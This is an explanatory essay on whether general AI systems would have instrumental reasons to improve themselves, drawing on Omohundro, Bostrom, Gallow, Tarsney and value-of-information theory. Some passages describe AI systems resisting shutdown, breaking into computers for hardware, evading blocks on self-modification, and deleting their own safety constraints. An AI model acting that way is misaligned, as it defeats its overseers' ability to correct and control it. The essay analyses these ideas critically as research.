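# Why a General AI System Might Want to Improve Itself

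## What self-improvement means and what a motive for it would be

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is any change a system makes to its knowledge, hardware, algorithms or successor that raises its ability to reach goals. The term covers both a program that looks up a fact it lacked and one that designs a stronger program to take over its work. Engineers already build systems that do versions of both. A separate question is whether a general AI system, one that can work on many kinds of problem, would have its own reasons to become more capable when nobody had asked it to.

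The expectation that intelligent machines would improve themselves is as old as the field of AI. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed self-improvement fifth among seven problems to study and suggested that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it, but did not explain why. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) considered the consequences. A machine that far outdid every human at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough" to tell them how to control it, a condition that many quotations omit.

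Steve Omohundro, who ran a company working on self-improving software, proposed a reason such a machine would start designing. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) told an audience in San Francisco that any system acting rationally would want to improve itself. The better-known statement of this claim is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) then recast the claim as one about goals that serve almost any purpose, and added many qualifications.

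### Goals and expected utility

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. If a chess machine's final goal is to win, owning a good book of openings is an instrumental goal, and the book is of no use to the machine once it stops helping it win. Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent when achieving it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A convergent goal can still be useless to a particular agent in a particular situation.

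A system does not need an inner life to have a motive for self-improvement. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent as having both goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and behaving in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. When writers in this literature say that a system "wants" more memory, they should mean only that it believes more memory would serve its goals and acts on that belief.

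Expected utility is the usual way to make that reckoning precise. A utility function *u* gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that better satisfy the final goal. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the largest total.

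Suppose the chess machine's utility is the number of games it wins, and it has time for ten games today. If it plays all ten, with an even chance of winning each, it can expect 10 × 0.5 = 5 wins. It could instead give up two games to study a book of openings, which it thinks has a 0.6 probability of being good. A good book would raise its chance of winning each remaining game to 0.8, for 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 expected wins. A bad book would leave its chance unchanged, for 8 × 0.5 = 4. Studying therefore gives 0.6 × 6.4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.44 expected wins, so the machine should study. If the probability of a good book were 0.3, studying would give only 4.72, and the machine should play all ten games. Because its utility counts only wins, the machine has a reason to study only when studying raises the number of wins it can expect.

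Real systems may not choose this way. Tarsney, who uses the model, calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption" and is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation must turn any agent into an expected-utility maximiser. The assumption is at least limited to how an agent chooses means to its ends, and doesn't restrict what those ends are.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

A system can improve itself by gaining information or hardware, rewriting its algorithms, or building a successor. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates all four with one imaginary chess robot.

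The chess robot gains information by, for example, buying chess books and hiring tutors. A fact it does not know is an information gap only if knowing it could change one of the robot's decisions. The population of Peru is not an information gap for the robot unless one of its decisions comes to depend on it.

Gaining hardware means getting faster processors, more memory, or more machines on which to run copies. Omohundro's robot breaks into other people's computers for this purpose. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) estimated from the historical trend in computing costs that, ten years after the arrival of a human-level AI, the same software on equally priced machines would run a thousand times faster than a person thinks. It could read an average book in a second and get through a college course in ten minutes. Hall distinguished processing speed from the ability to learn, because speed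 alone does not change what a program can eventually work out. A slower computer with the same program and enough memory would reach the same results.

Rewriting algorithms means changing the procedures by which the system computes. The robot makes its search through possible moves more efficient, so it plays better on the same hardware. Hardware and algorithms together make up a system's raw power, meaning how much and how well it can compute, apart from what it knows. McCarthy and colleagues allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was algorithmic, since nobody could write programs that took full advantage of those computers.

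A successor is a more capable system that an AI builds or turns itself into. Omohundro's robot eventually redesigns itself completely, while Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Replacing a whole system can change everything about it at once, including its purpose. A goal change is an unintended change to a system's final goals, through either modification or a successor. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro argues that this danger makes self-modification risky for the system itself, because if a rewrite shifts its goals even subtly, it may spend its whole future acting against the goals it has now.

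The line between gaining information and changing an algorithm is not always clear in today's AI systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an AI agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the numerical parameters of the underlying model and Σ is the scaffold around it (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic). An agent gains information when it saves a useful note to its memory, and it changes an algorithm when it rewrites its control logic. Retraining the parameters can do both, because a neural network's information and algorithms are stored in the same numbers.

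### Ability, instruction and motive

Being able to improve oneself, being told to, and having a reason to are different things, but the literature often conflates them. For example, one paragraph of Omohundro's 2007 talk defines a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can make changes to itself, then asserts that every rational system will want to make such changes. The definition covers only ability, so the claim about motive needs a separate argument.

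Current technical definitions concern ability and process. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a process in which an agent's own activity produces a learning signal, such as a test result or a critique, and an update rule uses that signal to make a lasting change to θ or Σ. A growing chat history does not count, because it is lost when the task ends. The definition does not include a reason for the agent to improve itself. Even the ability was in doubt for a long time. In 2007, Hall wrote that attempts to build a program that improved itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) instead describes self-improvement as increasingly feasible, now that language models can evaluate their own work.

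Much of the self-improvement that researchers now report happens because people instruct systems to do it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1959 passage in which Good wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", which implies that people assign the task. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) surveys agents of this type, which edit their own code, prompts or workflows and keep the edits that raise a benchmark score. Developers set up this loop, and a system can run it indefinitely without having any stake in the result.

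A system has a motive to improve itself, in the sense used here, if the improvement would help its own final goals more than it would hinder them, and the system would act on that without being asked. Those goals may well come from people. If someone tells a machine to win at chess and it then looks for more processors, it does so because they would improve its chances of winning, although nobody told it to look for them. A machine built with self-improvement as its final goal would also have a reason to improve, but a rather uninteresting one, since we could learn nothing from it about machines with other goals.

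Some designs are borderline cases. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, searches for rewrites of its own code. As Ren and colleagues explain, it adopts a rewrite only when it can prove that the change will raise its expected future reward. The machine searches for improvements because Schmidhuber designed it to, but it accepts each rewrite on the basis of its own utility, and no human has to approve it.

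The distinction also affects how much an experiment can show. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The ability stayed fixed while the instruction varied across three modes: "freedom", "happiness" and "improvement". This is a sensible way to separate instruction from ability, but it does not isolate motive, because drafting an improved prompt is a step of the loop in every mode, including "freedom".

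*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tests for the motive more directly, with a category called "desire-for-self-improvement". One statement in it is that the model could perform dramatically better if it were able to grow its cognitive power, and the grading instructions treat a "yes" as a sign of the desire. That inference seems too quick, because the statement is a prediction about performance, and a model could believe it without having any goal that better performance would serve. Agreement with a statement is also weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the tools to improve itself.

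### The word "drive"

Omohundro calls these built-in reasons "drives" and defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Read strictly, the definition does not imply feeling, since even a ball on a slope has a tendency to roll unless something stops it.

Bostrom objected to the word "drive" in a footnote, though he granted that it is short and evocative. The word suggests that an instrumental goal works on a machine as a psychological drive works on a person, through a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He gave the counterexample of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it avoids trouble that would interfere with most other goals, although nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to do it.

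Bostrom is more convincing here, partly because Omohundro's explanations invite the misreading. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro called the drives "analogous to human drives", and in his 2013 essay he still likened them to those of humans and animals. In his 2008 talk he went further, citing the eight-billion-dollar human self-improvement industry to support the idea that self-improvement is a kind of force of nature. But people buy self-help books for all sorts of reasons, many of them emotional, so their purchases are not evidence about how a chess machine would behave.

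Whether self-improvement is a drive or an instrumental goal affects what a system's makers must do about it. Hunger can persist when eating would do harm, so a person has to resist it. A taxpayer who moves to a country without income tax stops filing returns and feels no urge to continue. If a system's reason to improve itself resembles hunger, its makers must suppress it. If the reason resembles the taxpayer's reason for filing, it lasts only while improvement serves the system's goal on balance, and changing the goal or the drawbacks of improvement would remove it. The two authors disagree less than their wording suggests, since Omohundro also accepted that an agent will not follow a drive when it has an explicit payoff for doing otherwise, but "instrumental goal" remains the safer term.

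### Why the question matters for risk

If a system changes itself after developers test it, their results describe an earlier version. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) already asked whether anyone can be sure that such systems will behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement. Developers can retest a system after each round of improvement if it improves only when instructed. A system that improves itself without being asked could change in ways the existing tests don't cover before anyone knows there is something new to test.

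A system that improves itself might change its own safeguards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports early experiments with agents that could rewrite their own code, in which some deleted their safety constraints to speed up execution. The book concludes that alignment, the work of making a system's goals match what people intend, becomes "a moving target" in such agents. The agents need not have been hostile to delete the constraints, which slowed them down and which they could remove.

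Tarsney gives two reasons why developers would find it hard to rely on training to remove the motive before deployment, if most possible final goals do favour some instrumental goal by default. High intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as an aversion to power, and developers may find it difficult to confirm that training has produced the intended goals until the system is deployed. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, and thinks it unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to eliminate.

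Knowing that a motive exists would also help only a little in guarding against it. According to Bostrom, we can predict that an agent will pursue its convergent instrumental goals, but not the specific actions it will take to achieve them. A developer might correctly expect a system to seek more computing power and still not know where it would look for it.

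## Why almost any goal seems to favour self-improvement

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro bases his argument on his definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. If the system is powerful enough, he adds, those actions include changing its own software or hardware. It will choose these changes, like any other action, by their effect on its goal.

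The effects of self-modification last longer than those of most actions. A good move helps a chess machine in one game, but a more efficient search procedure or a faster way of learning chess helps in every later game. Omohundro said in 2008 that a system that makes such a change will have "better performance forever", so these systems will have a strong motive to improve themselves.

Omohundro argues that almost any goal favours self-improvement because almost every goal draws on the same resources. Any computation or physical work takes space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do work. In a 2007 talk, he called rational self-improving systems "devices for converting resources into expected utility". A system that seeks money and one that seeks world peace would use these resources differently, but each would achieve more by wasting less.

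The chess robot is meant to show that builders don't have to program a system to improve or protect itself. Its only goal is to win games, but that gives it a reason to rewrite its algorithms and to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro chose chess because it sounds harmless. An earlier speaker had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines.

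The 2007 version of the example depends on the robot's utility being the total number of games it wins in the future, which means there is always another game that a better algorithm could help it win. A robot built to win a single game would have far less to gain from rewriting itself, and might run out of time in that game while doing so.

Omohundro thought it hopeless to prevent self-improvement by blocking a system's access to its own code. If a modification serves the system's goal, the system will try to get around the block. Even a built-in revulsion to altering its source code might fail, because the system could build a separate agent to run the improved computations, or add a layer of software on top of itself and improve that. But this follows only if the modification is still worthwhile for the goal after accounting for the effort of getting around the restriction, and the talk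 doesn't estimate that effort.

### Would a system repair its own irrationality?

Omohundro also expects a system to remove its own irrationalities, meaning patterns of choice that use up resources without gaining anything it values. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep travelling from one city to the next without ever improving its position, and another agent could make money by selling it the tickets.

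Competition and natural selection remove such faults only when a situation exposes them. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro described a bird that evolution had not prepared for shiny car bumpers. It attacked its own reflection in one for hours every day for a month. A system that can inspect its own design could look for faults before a situation exposes them, and would have an incentive to remove each one "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". In the limit, Omohundro argues, it would become an expected-utility maximiser.

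Bostrom doubts that the incentive is so general. A system with inconsistent probabilities can lose money to a bookmaker who offers it a set of bets that each look favourable by its own beliefs. But a system that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving the inconsistency alone, and it saves the effort of fixing it. Omohundro already concedes most of this with his proviso that a repair must be worth the resources it takes. Under that proviso, a system could rationally keep many of its faults and never get near the limit he describes.

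The argument is also somewhat circular, because rational systems want to improve themselves and doing so is supposed to make them rational. A system that is only roughly goal-directed could still start the process and become more so, so the circularity doesn't defeat the argument. But a system that doesn't choose actions by their effect on a goal has no reason to start. Omohundro therefore claims too much in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* when he attributes the drives to "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", unless being advanced already includes being goal-directed.

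### Bostrom's convergence thesis

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that they help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values.

Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Self-improvement comes under the last three, most obviously cognitive enhancement. Under technology, he gives the example of a software agent that wants more efficient algorithms so that its mind runs faster on the same hardware. Under resources, he mentions using extra computers to run a superintelligence at greater speed.

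Bostrom expects many types of agent to want cognitive enhancement because better rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, making it more likely to achieve its final goals. He expects them to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. He heavily qualifies the claim about enhancement, however, because the abilities worth having depend on the agent's goals and situation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues more briefly that an agent becomes better at achieving its end goal by improving itself.

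Bostrom expects a rational agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly if it meets two conditions. Its final goals must be fairly unbounded, so that it can always use more of whatever it wants, and it must be in a position to become the first superintelligence. Being first might give it a decisive advantage over everyone else and let it shape the future of Earth-originating life and the cosmic resources within reach. Bostrom says this holds "at least in this special case" and doesn't make as strong a claim about ordinary cases.

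### Horizon, cost and gain

Omohundro's "forever" and Bostrom's "unbounded" both concern how much an agent still has to do. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. A system has N tasks left, succeeds at each with probability 0.5, and wants to succeed at as many as it can. It can give up 10 tasks and spend the time improving itself, after which it will succeed at each of the others with probability 0.6.

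| Tasks left (N) | Expected successes without improving | Expected successes after improving |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 18 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 594 |

The break-even point is 60 tasks. With fewer than that, the system should get on with its work as it is. In general, a change that costs *c* tasks and raises the probability of success from *p* to *q* is worth making when

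q(N − c) > pN, or equivalently N > qc / (q − p).

If the system had to give up 20 tasks to make the improvement, the break-even point would double to 120. Doubt about the result also raises the break-even point. If the system gives up only the original number of tasks, but thinks the change has an even chance of working and will otherwise leave its success rate at 0.5, its expected rate after the attempt is 0.55. It then needs more than 110 tasks to make the attempt worthwhile.

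The motive to self-improve can also disappear after repeated improvements. Suppose the system can keep making the same improvement, each time giving up 10 tasks to add another 0.1 to its success rate. Starting with 100 tasks and a success rate of 0.5, it expects 54 successes after one round, 56 after two, 56 after three and 54 after four. A fifth round would make it perfect, but with only 50 tasks left, it would expect 50 successes, the same as if it had never improved.

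If performance improves "forever", N has no limit, and any lasting gain eventually outweighs any finite loss. But a system that cares less about later tasks may still do better not to improve itself, even if the tasks never run out. Suppose each task counts for 2% less than the one before. Skipping 10 tasks multiplies the value of everything that follows by 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, and 0.82 × 0.6 is 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 it started with. If each task counts for only 1% less, the result is 0.54, and the system should improve itself.

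### From "useful" to "will pursue"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent writers on the dangers of AI, restated the argument in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," they wrote, because whatever you want, you can probably achieve it better by making yourself smarter. They did not think the AI systems of the time could rework themselves at will, and guessed that those systems probably had no preference to be different yet. They also warned that an AI would fix what it regards as flaws, which may differ from what people regard as flaws.

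The reason they give is about the value of being smarter, while their conclusion is about what AIs will do. *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, objects to the same step in Bostrom's thesis. An agent may well benefit from *having* resources or better cognition, but it does not follow that *pursuing* them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow won't try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt would probably fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to enhance its cognition.

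Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller downsides than we do in getting such things. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer seems to overlook the agent's abilities. In the illustration, the system gives up 10 tasks because the improvement takes time, and how much time depends on what the system can do as well as on what it wants. If it could make the same change in the time of one task, anything more than 6 tasks would be enough for it to come out ahead. Still, Gallow is right that nobody can work out the size of the downsides just from knowing that the system is intelligent.

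Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments also need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The illustration assumed one by measuring progress in expected successes. Bostrom's definition instead refers to the chance that the agent realises its goal, which can barely change even when expected successes rise. If the system needed only one success out of its 100 tasks, it would already be almost certain to get it, so four extra expected successes would barely raise its chance of realising its goal.

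### What the formal models prove

In an earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares try to express the argument mathematically. They model a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and extra resources make more actions available. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. It may not care about some regions at all, and the paper examines whether the agent will leave those regions alone.

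They prove that the agent won't leave such a region alone if it can extract resources there without a lasting loss and use them to reach a better outcome elsewhere than it otherwise could. Every optimal strategy then includes extracting resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it stands to gain more elsewhere than it could lose there. In their toy example, each region is a string of bits. The agent wants ones in the regions it cares about, and it can burn bits for energy or use energy to flip a zero to a one. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

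This result is about resources, so it covers self-improvement only to the extent that processors are a resource. The model assumes that the agent already finds the best possible strategy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this more or less makes it omniscient. Such an agent has no false beliefs to correct and no slow algorithms to replace. They also find the model awkward for studying "intelligence enhancement", because it treats the agent as separate from its environment. The model could represent extra computing power by letting the agent act more often than once every hundred turns, but they consider that ad hoc. They suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal incentives to acquire computing power or become more rational, and leave such a model for future research.

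*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could earn from there, across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step, while an agent that can pick the better of two states to stay in can expect 2/3.

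The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose going left leads to one state where the agent can stay, and going right leads to two. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward of the left-hand state with that of one of the right-hand states makes right the better choice. Every function that favours left can therefore be paired with one that favours right. Some functions that favour right remain unpaired, so most reward functions favour right. This count gives every such rearrangement equal weight, although designers may be much more likely to choose some reward functions than others.

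The same reasoning applies to shutdown. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward could usually end up in many different states, and being off is only one of them, so most reward functions make it optimal to stay on. For example, in a version of Pac-Man with the usual score removed, most reward functions favour keeping Pac-Man alive.

Turner and colleagues prove nothing about self-improvement, and their results concern optimal policies, which leave no room for it. Even resource accumulation is only a conjecture in their paper, and only for agents that give the distant future almost full weight. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to a wide range of other decision procedures, including any that depend on the expected utility of outcomes. This matters because a system has to be imperfect to have anything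 to improve. But the conclusion is still about keeping options open. To apply it to self-improvement, someone would have to show that improving itself leaves the system with more options, in the sense the theorems require, than carrying on as it is.

Tarsney comes closest to a proof about self-improvement itself. In this model, the agent's utility function is generated at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance. Each option gives the agent a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) to choose from later. In the simplest sense, one option gives the agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does, plus at least one more. The agent is then more likely than not to choose it, since it can't do worse and might do better. If the option expands the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some small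 risk to get it.

Free information meets the basic condition of never shrinking the set, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as information of this kind if it lets an agent extract more from the evidence it already has. The argument therefore does support this kind of self-improvement, provided it is free. Tarsney considers the case for computing power more tenuous, because it assumes that more computing power helps with any goal.

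Most real improvements require giving something up. In the illustration, a system that gives up 10 of its 100 tasks loses any chance, however small, of succeeding at all 100, but it can expect to succeed at more tasks on average. The simplest measure of power ranks one option above another only if it offers everything the other does, so it cannot rank these two. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices will rarely, if ever, meet this demanding condition, and proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what randomly generated agents will choose.

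To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest should rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest should make the good outcome more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Two upgrades might differ in this way, with one preventing rare disasters and the other making rare successes more likely. We couldn't say which the agent would want without knowing something about its goals.

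The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so most agents would find it tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or the downsides of seeking it were very large. Bostrom's example of an AI that could become the first superintelligence is an agent of this sort. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from all-powerful and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about what agents will do.

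### Why Gallow finds no bias towards enhancement

Gallow uses similar tools but finds less support for the idea. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more than two acts to choose from, or a series of decisions to make, she tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or allow her more choices later.

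The bias against chance comes from averaging. If an act could lead to many outcomes, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers and will probably be middling. If an act has one certain outcome, its utility is a single random number, which is more often very high or very low, so the act is more often the best or the worst one available. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

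Gallow finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement and gives Sia no better than even odds of choosing it. The odds may be worse, because Sia won't know what she will choose after her cognition changes, so enhancing it seems to leave more to chance.

Tarsney and Gallow can both be right about the mathematics, because they differ on what counts as the same outcome. Gallow thinks a realistic model should let Sia care about how she reaches a result as well as the result itself. Making a million paperclips after enhancing herself is then a different outcome from making a million without doing so, and her desires for the two are independent. Enhancement therefore largely stops being useful as a means. In Tarsney's argument about free information, the agent can reach the same outcomes whether or not it improves itself, so improvement matters only for what it leads to.

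Gallow's approach makes sense if we know nothing about a system's goals. But Omohundro and Bostrom mostly have in mind goals like winning at chess, where a machine's utility counts only wins and not whether it rewrote itself along the way. Tarsney's model is better for those goals. Tarsney also suggests that the result might hold even if agents do have preferences about the means. An intrinsic aversion to seeking power is no more likely in advance than an intrinsic attraction to it, so the instrumental reason could still make seeking power more likely overall. Tarsney doesn't prove this or settle how much such an agent would give up for power.

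Later work has mostly addressed the wider dispute about power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow and adds that some arguments for power-seeking may depend heavily on technical assumptions about how a system is built. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses convergence in an argument about human override of AI systems, replies that Gallow still finds the two biases this argument needs, towards preserving desires and towards having more choices later. It concedes that the size of these biases is an open question. Neither is a bias towards self-improvement. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes only whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

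*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the more basic objection that convergence scenarios tend to imagine an agent with a single overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals. The paper argues that an intelligent system needs many values to remain adaptive in an unpredictable world. A system with several values can still have a motive to improve itself. Omohundro considered a chess robot that also plays checkers and has to weigh one game against the other. A faster processor would help it with both. But the more things a system values, the more likely it is that an upgrade would damage one of them, and the system would have to count that against the upgrade.

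## How missing information gives a reason to improve

Tarsney's argument gives most agents a reason to accept free information, because they can always ignore what they learn. It doesn't establish how strong that reason is, or which facts a particular agent would look for. We can use decision theory to work out both if we know the agent's goal and beliefs, and many facts turn out to have no value to the agent.

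### What a fact is worth

Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures the information in an event by its probability alone. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, objected that if losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information by that measure. Howard's alternative also counts the consequences. The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of deciding with it minus the expected utility of deciding without it:

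Value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

The first term averages over all the results *e* the agent might see, with the agent taking the best action *a* for each. In the second term, the agent has to pick one action without seeing a result.

Howard gives the example of a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely. The company wins the contract if it bids less than the rival, and then earns its bid minus its cost. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Knowing its own cost in advance would add only 1/96. Knowing the rival's bid would double the expected profit, because the company could bid just under the rival whenever the rival's bid was above the company's expected cost.

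These figures are for perfect information, so they set an upper limit on what any real investigation is worth. The company should pay at most 1/96 for any study of its own costs. Knowing both numbers would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains, so an agent that valued its information gaps one at a time could underestimate the benefit of filling several.

A smaller example shows when information is worth nothing. A system must choose between option A, which is right with probability 0.6, and option B, which is right with probability 0.4. The right choice scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. Without more information, the system should choose A, and its expected score is 0.6. Suppose it can first run a free test that names the right option either 80% or 60% of the time, regardless of whether A or B is right.

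| | 80% accurate test | 60% accurate test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the test names B | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Probability that B is right if the test names it | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Expected payoff with the test | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Value of the test | 0.20 | 0 |

The 60% test changes the system's beliefs. If the result is B, the system goes from thinking A is more likely to thinking A and B are equally likely. But the test fills no information gap, because no result makes B the better choice. The system can do just as well by choosing A every time without the test.

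Two such tests can still be useful together, even though each is worthless alone. If their errors are independent and both tests indicate B, then B is right with probability 0.6 and the system should switch. Using both tests raises its expected payoff by 0.048, to 0.648.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same principle in a benchmark for AI agents. An agent has to make a plan, but its records are missing some facts that matter and that only a person knows. A solver calculates how much the agent could lose by not knowing each fact, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The benchmark also includes control cases in which knowing the missing fact would not change the best plan.

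A fact is worth more if the system can use it repeatedly. Suppose the system faces the A-or-B choice 50 times, the right option stays the same, and it never finds out how its choices turned out. Using the 80% test once raises its expected total from 30 to 40. But if it sees the result of its first choice, it knows the right option from then on, and the test raises the total only from 49.6 to 49.8. Because acting can also provide information, *Unintended Consequences* (2026) values an action by its immediate utility plus the discounted value of making later choices with better beliefs.

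### Good's theorem

Free information did not make the agent worse off in any of these examples. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, it never does. Frank Ramsey had sketched the theorem in the 1920s but did not publish it, as Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in Hosiasson's 1931 paper.

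The proof is short. Let *a\** be the action the agent would take without looking. Whatever result it sees, it can still take *a\**, so the best action given that result must be at least as good as *a\** given that result. Averaging over the possible results gives

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a\* | e) = EU(a\*)

The left-hand side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right-hand side is the expected utility of acting at once. They are equal only if *a\** is still one of the best actions after every possible result, as option A is with the 60% test.

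Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The agent must lose nothing by making the observation, and the observation must not change the state of the world or the available actions. The agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. It must also judge actions by what they would cause, which not every decision theory requires.

### Reading incentives from a causal diagram

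In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to tell which facts an agent might want without knowing the exact probabilities or payoffs. They draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, with nodes for its decision, its utility and the other variables. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent knows that variable when it decides.

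A variable has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision would let the agent do better. This is provably possible only if the variable still carries information about utility once the agent has taken account of its decision and everything else it observes. Otherwise the agent's other knowledge blocks every path by which the variable could be informative, a condition called d-separation. The method covers only variables that the decision doesn't influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses the term "observation incentive" for an agent's reason to want to observe such a variable.

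Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university program that aims to predict students' grades accurately. In their hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these, so the program has no incentive to observe it. The program does have an incentive to observe the school. Once it knows the school, it has no incentive to observe race, because race is related to the grade only through the school. If the university stops the program from seeing the school, the program gains an incentive to observe race. Designers who cut off one source of information may therefore give a system a reason to seek another.

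The diagrams are better at ruling out a motive than at establishing one. A variable that passes would be valuable under some probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram, but perhaps not under the actual ones. The 60% test passes because its result depends on which option is right, yet it is worthless. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and requires the causal relationships to be known. Because the analyst draws in the extra arrow, the diagram doesn't show whether the agent could get the fact, or whether getting it would be worth the effort.

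### Agents that want knowledge for its own sake

An agent whose final goal was knowledge would want to know the population of Peru, though our chess machine has no use for it. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. It is a variation on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, and that no real computer could run.

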